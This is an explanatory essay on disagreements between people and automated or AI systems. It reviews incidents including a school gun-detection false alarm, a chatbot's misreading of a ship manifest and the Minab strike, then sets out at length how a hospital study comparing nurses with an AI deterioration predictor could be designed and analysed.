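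Four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports the students' allegation that eight officers ran at them, several with guns drawn, made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". If that is true, this false alarm could have led to a shooting, and anyone deciding how readily to call armed police should take that risk into account. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review.

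The lawsuit also alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. If the software's scores were calibrated, about nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. But Matthews reports that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools over two years required the schools to notify the police. Either very few of those alerts had scores that high, or the scores greatly overstated the risk.

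### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In Baltimore, people had disagreed with the software before anyone acted, but in another recent case the first person to see an AI system's mistake passed it on. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), Raw Story's summary of the CNN story.

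American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials determined that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating writes that military planes were already in the air by then.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. It doesn't say what the ship was actually carrying, and according to Keating, it doesn't say how officials discovered the mistake. They might have read the manifest themselves, asked a specialist or received new intelligence. Finding the mistake in the manifest would suggest that a simple check could have stopped the report before it circulated, while learning of it from new intelligence would suggest that the military was lucky. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion about what would have followed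 a boarding.

To Keating, the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the analyst may also have had no evidence against the chatbot's answer and not looked for any. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source.

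How people passed the claim on could have made this worse. A commander who reads "the ship is carrying nuclear components" in an analyst's report may assume that a trained person concluded this from the evidence. If the analyst had only repeated the chatbot's answer, the report added no second opinion, and everyone who passed the claim on would have made it look better supported without adding any evidence.

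### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a military base.

An American analyst had noticed the change years earlier and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, and the commanders never saw the note.

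The analyst was right and the database was wrong, but this was hardly a disagreement, because nobody with the authority to cancel the strike seems to have seen both. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand, so it belongs with the older automation. It is unclear whether anyone used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

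*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the military used the Maven Smart System, an AI program made by Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the wider campaign. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and, according to The Decoder, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

AI has not been shown to have caused the attack on the school. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment in which outdated maps failed to show the school and the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed "human error in wartime", and he concludes that AI's role is unclear. Both accounts could be partly true, since software can put a site on a target list because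 a person failed to correct the record it relies on.

Even a very capable model would probably have repeated the mistake if it had only the old record, and its agreement with the database would have meant little because both relied on the same evidence. Some targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times hope that software can compare targets with outside sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. That might have identified the school, because the outside sources don't depend on the database. Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. How much that helps will depend on whether Maven can find notes like the one from 2019.

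### Who knew and who could act

| Incident | System | Who or what had it right | Did that reach the people acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning, 1983 | Satellites and computer (older automation) | Petrov | Yes, because he made the report |
| Überlingen, 2002 | TCAS (older automation) | TCAS, given what the Boeing was doing | Yes, but the crew followed the controller |
| Baltimore County, 2025 | Omnilert (AI) | The officials who cancelled the alert | Not in time |
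| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot (AI) | The officials who found the error | Yes, after planes had taken off |
| Minab, 2026 | Target database (older automation), with AI's role unclear | The analyst in 2019 | No |

Before the harm occurred, someone had correctly judged that there was no threat in Baltimore County and no military target in Minab. A more accurate gun detector would send principals fewer false alerts, but a principal could still mistake a cancelled alert for a live one. Replacing the picture on every recipient's phone when staff cancel an alert would help, regardless of the detector's accuracy. In Minab, the equivalent would have been a link between the analyst's tool and the target database.

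The crew at Überlingen received the right instruction, but they needed to know in advance which source to obey. Such a rule is easier to write when the two sides disagree about what to do, as they did there, than when they disagree about whether a danger exists. Always believing the satellites would have been disastrous in 1983, but always ignoring them would have made them useless.

Keating argues that keeping a "human in the loop" doesn't remove the risks of military AI. These incidents support that argument, since people took part in every decision and caused several of the errors. But human review can still be useful. In Baltimore County, reviewers correctly dismissed the alert within two minutes, and if the principal had seen their decision, hardly anyone would have heard about the incident.

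### Why incidents can't give error rates

Correct alarms and correct overrides seldom make the news, so a collection of incidents can badly misrepresent who is usually right. Suppose people overrule a warning system 1,000 times and are right 900 times. If newspapers report 1% of the correct overrides, because nothing happened, and half of the mistaken ones, because someone got hurt, readers will see 9 correct overrides and 50 mistaken ones.

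| | Number | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| The person was right to overrule the system | 900 | 9 |
| The person was wrong to overrule it | 100 | 50 |

Overruling the system was a mistake in 85% of the 59 reports, but the true figure was 10%. Collecting more reports in the same way would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

With missile warnings, the distortion makes people look better. American officers also dismissed false warnings of a Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, which came from a training program and a faulty computer chip. Dismissing a warning of a nuclear missile attack has been right every time so far, because no such attack has ever happened. The record is therefore some evidence of how well officers recognise false alarms, but it can't show whether they would recognise a real attack.

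The Baltimore inspector general's figures are more useful than a single incident because they include alerts that led to nothing. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required the schools to notify the police. Of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required notifying the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

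Even these figures can't show how many guns the software missed, because a missed gun produces no alert to count. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has ruled on that claim. Even if it is true, estimating how often the system misses guns would require a count of all the guns that passed in front of its cameras.

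Incident reports also simplify what went wrong. The title of *Incident 1250*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the Baltimore case, describes an alleged false positive that "prompts" a police search, but omits the cancellation and the principal's call 11 minutes later. Someone who counted such titles to compare the dangers of different technologies would attribute this case to inaccurate software, even though staff had already corrected the software's mistake.

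Some incidents take years to become public, and others may never become public. Petrov's story emerged only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the false report about the Chinese ship became known because four people talked to CNN. A rise in known AI incidents could therefore mean that the systems are making more mistakes, that more people are using them, or that more people are willing to talk.

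## How to design a study that shows which side is right

Suppose a hospital's ward nurses and an AI system both predict which patients will suddenly deteriorate. They often disagree, and the hospital wants to know whose warnings to act on. To measure each side's error rates, it has to record every case from the start, including those in which nothing happens.

Nurses recognize patients in danger well enough to be worth comparing with AI. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. After a rating of 3 or 4, the risk of a transfer to intensive care within a day was 2.6%, compared with 0.15% for patients in general. The study did not compare the nurses with an AI system, but its methods are a useful starting point for a study that does.

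### What counts as a case

Software can update its estimate many times during a hospital stay, while a nurse might give one rating per shift, so comparing the nurse's rating with the software's highest estimate could make the software look better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same warning system in two ways. The area under the ROC curve was 0.86 when they used the highest prediction before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they scored every prediction separately. The positive predictive value of an alert also fell, from 14.5% to 4%.

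In the hospital's study, a case is one patient at the start of one eight-hour shift. A case is dangerous if the patient seriously deteriorates before the next shift begins, so each deterioration is counted in only one case.

### Recording both verdicts blind

The AI runs silently, and the nurse gives her verdict before she sees the AI's. If she saw it first, her agreement would be much weaker evidence.

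Information can also leak from the nurse to the software. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a warning system that treats patterns in nurses' record-keeping as a sign that they are watching a patient more closely. If a worried nurse takes extra blood pressure readings, such software may flag the patient because she took them. That could make it a useful alarm, but not an independent second opinion. The hospital should give the software only data from before the nurse starts her assessment, and note whether doctors had already begun to investigate.

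Researchers can check how much a system depends on clues from doctors' actions by discarding predictions made after doctors acted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that discarding predictions made after the first order for a lactic acid test reduced the area under the ROC curve to 0.75 under one definition of sepsis. Discarding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference.

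### Probabilities and decisions

Both sides should state the probability that the patient will deteriorate and, separately, whether they would call a doctor now, so that nobody mistakes a difference in thresholds for a disagreement about the risk. The hospital sets the software's alarm threshold before the study begins.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected both kinds of answer from 227 radiologists. The slider for probabilities had a lowest band, "highly unlikely", that ran from 0 to 10%. On a ward where 1% of cases are dangerous, nearly every patient would belong in that band, so nurses need a scale with more detail at the bottom, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300, 1 in 100, 1 in 30, 1 in 10 and 1 in 3.

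A coarse rating scale also limits the analysis. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared nurses with five early warning scores, which are formulas that add up points for abnormal vital signs, on 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome. It sorted the nurses' ratings into three levels of urgency, and the top level already included about 60% of the patients who died or went to intensive care within a day. There was no stricter level, so the data can't show how well the nurses would have done if they had raised fewer alarms.

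### Separating information from skill

If the bedside nurse does better than the AI, it may be because she can see that the patient is grey and confused. To find out, the hospital can ask a second nurse to judge some of the same cases from the record alone. Comparing the two nurses shows what being at the bedside adds, while comparing the second nurse with the AI shows which makes better use of the record. The swap test that Alur and colleagues devised can detect from past records whether nurses used information the AI didn't have, but not where that information came from.

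Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists chest X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's probabilities, or with both. The history, which the AI never had, improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's probabilities made no difference on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they could forget their earlier answers. This let the researchers estimate how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading:

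log of reported odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the odds from their own reading

An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1 and adjusts the AI's likelihood ratio for what she has already seen in the X-ray. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b was less than d). They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

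### Several nurses and repeated runs

A study with one nurse tests only that nurse. In the Mayo study, reviewers confirmed 79% of the possible deteriorations identified by nurses with more than a year's experience, compared with 68% of those identified by newer nurses. The hospital should include many nurses, record which nurse gave each verdict, and have a second nurse independently rate some of the patients at the bedside.

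Mayo's researchers had two nurses judge whether the patient was deteriorating in each of 611 patient-shifts, and the nurses agreed 93% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that their judgments were reliable, because two nurses who each flagged 2% of patients at random would agree 96% of the time.

The hospital should keep the software on one version throughout the study. If the software uses a language model, the hospital should also run it several times on the same record, using the answer format planned for the wards, since format can change a model's verdict. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) took seven outputs from a language model and kept only the findings that recurred often enough. If the hospital plans to use the majority verdict from seven runs, it should test that majority verdict and count all seven runs on one patient as one case.

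### An outcome that neither side determines

Transfer to intensive care is easy to find in records, but a nurse's worry can help cause it. *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process* notes that the decision also depends on doctors' opinions, patients' wishes, warning scores and available beds. Death and cardiac arrest are clearer outcomes, but they come late, and arrests are rare. The Mayo study recorded only seven arrests in 31,159 patient-shifts.

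The choice of outcome can reverse the result. In Rome, the nurses predicted admission to intensive care better than all five scores, but they predicted death worse than four of them. Bonadia and colleagues suggest that a nurse's urgent rating may itself help a patient get an intensive care bed. Nurses may also be good at recognising patients whom intensive care could save, and these are not always the patients most likely to die. The hospital should therefore report deaths and arrests separately from transfers.

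Defining deterioration by vital signs, such as blood pressure below a set level, may be less neutral than it seems. It could favour software trained to forecast those numbers, and staff measure them more often in patients they are worried about.

### Treatment that prevents the harm

Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose nurses flag 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment prevents this in 20 of them. The nurses then appear to have been right about only ten. The silent AI flags 100 other patients, of whom 25 would deteriorate without help, and all 25 do because nobody acts on its warnings. The AI appears to have been right two and a half times as often as the nurses, although more of the nurses' warnings were correct.

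Harmful decisions can also make a prediction look good. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours do not get it, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model seems accurate even though using it shortens lives. The researchers also show, for a simple case, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to rely on it, using it has not changed patients' outcomes.

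The hospital should therefore count a deterioration even if treatment stopped it. In the Mayo study, three reviewers examined each of 492 possible deteriorations without knowing the nurse's rating. They decided whether the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. They confirmed 380, more than twice the 169 transfers, arrests and calls to the emergency team in the whole study. Reviewers' opinions are less firm evidence than deaths, but they can identify patients whom treatment saved.

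### The table of results

The invented results below are for 97,000 cases, of which 970 were dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 600 | 960 | 38% |
| Only the AI flags | 116 | 4,802 | 2.4% |
| Only the nurse flags | 78 | 1,921 | 3.9% |
| Neither flags | 176 | 88,347 | 0.2% |

The AI caught 716 of the dangerous cases (74%) and the nurses caught 678 (70%). This difference comes entirely from the cases where they disagreed, so the evidence about who catches more is in the 194 dangerous cases they disagreed on.

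Quinn McNemar introduced the standard test for such a comparison in 1947. If the two sides were equally good at catching deterioration, each disputed dangerous case would be like a coin toss, as likely to be the nurse's catch as the AI's. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

(116 − 78)² / (116 + 78) = 7.4

If the two sides were equally sensitive, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and a value of 7.4 or more about 0.6% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that this simple version and the mid-p version have similar power, while the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions need more cases. *TRIAGE*, a review of ways to evaluate medical AI, says researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

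The hospital should run the test separately on the safe cases. The nurses were right in 4,802 disputes over safe cases and the AI in 1,921, because the AI raised twice as many false alarms. The nurses were right in 71% of all disputes, so combining the safe and dangerous cases would hide the AI's advantage on the dangerous ones.

Overall, the AI caught 38 more deteriorations than the nurses and raised 2,881 more false alarms, or about 76 for each extra deterioration caught. The nurses were slightly better at distinguishing patients who would deteriorate from those who would not (d′ of 2.40 against 2.19), so the AI's higher sensitivity reflects a lower threshold for raising an alarm. Because the hospital also collected probabilities, it can compare the nurses and the AI at the same number of alarms.

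Following the AI alone is never the best policy in this example. A flag raised only by a nurse is worth acting on if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm (1,921 / 78). For a flag raised only by the AI, the threshold is about 41 times (4,802 / 116). Between those two thresholds the hospital should follow the nurses, and above 41 it should respond to a flag from either side.

### How many cases the study needs

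Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split among disputed dangerous cases, using the usual 5% level of significance. The number of such cases it needs is

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If the two sides disagree on a fifth of dangerous cases, the study needs 194 / 0.2 = 970 dangerous cases. If 1% of all cases are dangerous, it needs 970 / 0.01 = 97,000 cases in total.

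The four Mayo wards had 100 beds and three shifts a day, so even with every bed full, they would take nearly 11 months to produce 97,000 cases. If people and the AI disagreed on a fifth of the 169 transfers, arrests and emergency calls in the Mayo study, there would be only about 34 disputes, and the chance of detecting a 60–40 split would be about 20%.

The total depends heavily on how often the two sides disagree, which the hospital won't know in advance. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, the share of dangerous cases in dispute can range from the difference in sensitivity (4 percentage points here) to the share expected if the two sides made errors independently (about 41%). In the table, the difference stays at 4 points.

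| Dangerous cases in dispute | Split | Disputed dangerous cases needed | All cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70–30 | 47 | 47,000 |
| 20% | 60–40 | 194 | 97,000 |
| 40% | 55–45 | 783 | about 196,000 |

After a few months, the hospital can count the disputes among dangerous cases, without looking at which side was right, and adjust the size of the study. It should also allow for repeated judgments of the same patients. The Mayo study's 31,159 patient-shifts came from only 3,185 patients, and a nurse who misjudges a patient on Monday may do so again on Tuesday. McNemar's test treats those errors as independent, so the real study needs more cases and an analysis that groups them by patient and nurse.

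### Which cases to check

Hospital records show deaths and transfers for everyone, but paying reviewers to read all 97,000 files would be very expensive. Checking only some cases can cause verification bias, an error that arises when a rater's verdict affects whether, or how carefully, anyone checks the case.

Mayo's reviewers examined only cases that nurses had flagged. If the hospital did the same, it would find 678 dangerous cases. The nurses would have caught all of them and the AI 600. The nurses' sensitivity would appear to be 100% and the AI's 88%, but the true figures are 70% and 74%.

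Checking every case that either side flagged compares the two fairly, but makes both look too good (85% and 90%), because nobody finds the 176 cases that both missed. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* describes this design, which gives reliable ratios between tests. The study's planners estimated that they would need more than 25,500 women to detect an increase in sensitivity from 60% to 80%, assuming that 0.8% had the disease and a quarter missed follow-up.

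The comparison can still go wrong if researchers later try other thresholds. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* (Glueck, Lamb and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which 100 of 10,000 people have a disease, but the study finds only 45 of them. The first test sends 34% of the people with the disease for a definitive check, and the second sends 8%. The true ROC areas are 0.64 for the first test and 0.70 for the second, but the study reports 0.82 and 0.75. The worse test appears better because more of the cases it detects get checked.

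The best compromise is to review every flagged case and a random sample of the cases that both sides called safe. With a sample of 5,000, the hospital would review about 13,500 files, or 14% of all its files. Each file in the sample would represent about 18 unreviewed ones. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical screening in India, used this kind of weighting. It grouped women by their results on three tests, then weighted 670 women with biopsy results to represent all 2,331.

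Reweighting assumes that, within each combination of verdicts, the cases someone checked resemble those nobody checked. The assumption fails if reviewers choose to check the cases that look most worrying. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) offers newer ways to make the correction, but these rely on a similar assumption.

Sampling also makes the estimate of the nurses' sensitivity uncertain. The sample of 5,000 would contain about ten dangerous cases on average, but it could easily contain five or 18 by chance, so the estimate could range from about 61% to 77%. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) found that the corrected ROC area varied between 0.550 and 0.852 when they changed the number of missed cases in one simulated dataset from none to four.

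If the hospital only wants to know which side catches more, it can review just the 6,917 disputed cases. Reviewing a random half of them would save more money but reduce the power from 80% to about 50%.

A study could save a lot of work by starting with patients who are known to have deteriorated. It would take 970 of them and perhaps 2,000 who stayed well, hide the outcomes, and ask nurses and the AI to judge the earlier records. Reweighting the results could correct for the inflated share of patients who deteriorated. But nurses who see so many sick patients may raise more alarms than usual. They would also see only the records, so this design can't test the value of what nurses notice at the bedside but don't record.

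Running the AI on another patient costs almost nothing, so it would make little sense for the hospital to randomly choose which assessment each patient gets first and give the other only to patients whom the first flags. That design is an option when one of the assessments is expensive, but *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* says it needs about as many assessments as giving both to everyone, and twice as many patients.

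### Reviewers from one side

Reviewers can share the blind spots of the people they are judging. Suppose nurses and the AI are each right in half of 194 disputes, but the reviewers are nurses who repeat their colleagues' mistake in 40% of the disputes that the AI got right. The reviewers will conclude that the nurses were right about 70% of the time. This result would be highly significant under McNemar's test, and a larger study would make it more significant without correcting the error.

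Agarwal and colleagues used five experienced chest radiologists as their reference standard, and say that they measured agreement with this panel rather than with the truth. The panel had also read the clinical histories, so some of the benefit of giving radiologists the history may have come from making them think more like the panel, including when the history was misleading.

The Mayo study used a more mixed panel, with a doctor, an experienced nurse and a third reviewer who could be a doctor, a nurse or a nurse practitioner. Among the confirmed deteriorations, the doctor dissented in 33 cases and the nurse in 32, so the nurses showed no sign of favouring their own profession. But a mixed panel can still share errors that most clinicians make. The hospital should hide both verdicts from the reviewers, remove comments that reveal them, and include cases that neither side flagged. It can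 also test the panel on patients who soon died or had a cardiac arrest, showing the reviewers only the records from before the event.

At a minimum, the standard used to score a rater should not include her own judgments. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) scored each of five radiologists against the majority opinion of the other four, although a radiologist could still benefit from errors she shared with her colleagues.

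### What each side's information is worth

Knowing which side is more accurate doesn't tell the hospital whether it needs both. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, a team that includes the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, measure how much one side's information could improve decisions that already use the other's:

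added value of the AI = best result using both verdicts − best result using the nurse's verdict

The "best result" is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve if they knew how often each combination of verdicts proves dangerous, so it is an upper limit on what real people achieve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that a better benchmark score shows that an AI is more useful on its own, but not that it adds more to what the nurses know.

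The table applies this measure to the hospital's results. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm, and a miss counts as a different number of units in each row.

| Cost of a miss | Harm using nurses only | Harm using AI only | Harm using both | AI adds | Nurses add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11,641 | 13,382 | 11,641 | 0 | 1,741 |
| 50 | 17,481 | 18,462 | 16,483 | 998 | 1,979 |
| 100 | 32,081 | 31,162 | 25,283 | 6,798 | 5,879 |

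If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, adding the AI to the nurses' verdicts doesn't improve decisions. When a nurse has cleared a patient, the AI's flag correctly raises the estimated risk, but only to 2.4%, which is below the 3.2% threshold for action. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the same flag is worth acting on.

Shah and colleagues found this effect in readings of 500 chest X-rays. They looked at the 10% of cases in which a radiologist and an AI classifier disagreed most. When misses and false alarms were equally bad, the radiologist's opinion would have left the best decision unchanged in 11% of these cases. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, that figure rose to 97%, even though the radiologists knew just as much. A hospital that sends its biggest disagreements to a specialist may therefore waste much of the specialist's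 time.

Guo and colleagues (2025) applied their measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as a reference standard that didn't depend on the radiologists' or the AI's judgment. Each of five AI models provided information that the radiologists' reports lacked, and vice versa. In a study of deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's judgments about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people did not use much of the information in those predictions.

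The team also tested whether the measure predicts which AI helps people more. In an experiment with 421 people guessing house prices, two models were about equally accurate, but one used two facts that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. That model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the other's 6.0. When an explanation highlighted where each model had information that people tended to lack, the reductions were 6.9 points for the model with the disguised facts and 5.3 for the other.

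*ComplLLM* applies the same idea to written records. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to pick out findings in radiologists' reports that a given AI risk score had not used. To test it, they built risk scores that left out fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and the model could recover such missing information. On a ward, a similar tool could read nurses' notes and show a doctor what the AI had missed.

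### Whether acting on the warnings helps

A more accurate warning helps only if someone responds to it well. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of steps from collecting data to treating the patient. Bonadia and colleagues cite an emergency department tool that predicted outcomes better than clinicians but showed no benefit for patients.

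Testing whether alerts benefit patients requires a randomised trial. The CONCERN trial's protocol calls for randomising groups rather than individual patients, and for measuring deaths, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers, length of stay and readmissions. Randomising whole wards makes sense because a nurse who receives alerts about some of her patients may also change how she treats the others.

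After the accuracy study, the hospital could run a smaller trial on disputed cases alone, sending a doctor to a random half of the patients whom only the AI flags. No patient would lose care they would otherwise have had. If 2.4% deteriorate without the visit and the visit prevents half of these cases, the hospital would need about 1,930 patients in each group for 80% power. At the rate of AI-only flags in the example, the same 100 beds would provide enough patients for both groups in a little over eight months.

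| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Which side catches more deteriorations? | Blind verdicts on the same patients, with a check of every disputed case |
| How many do both miss? | A random sample of cases that both call safe |
| Is the difference due to information or skill? | A second nurse who sees only the record |
| Is it worth consulting both sides? | A value-of-information analysis with stated costs for each error |
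| How do nurses respond when the AI is badly wrong? | Joint activity testing |
| What if a decision hides the outcome, as jailing a defendant does? | Random assignment of the AI's advice, with limits on the unseen errors |
| Do patients benefit from the AI's warnings? | A randomised trial of acting on them |
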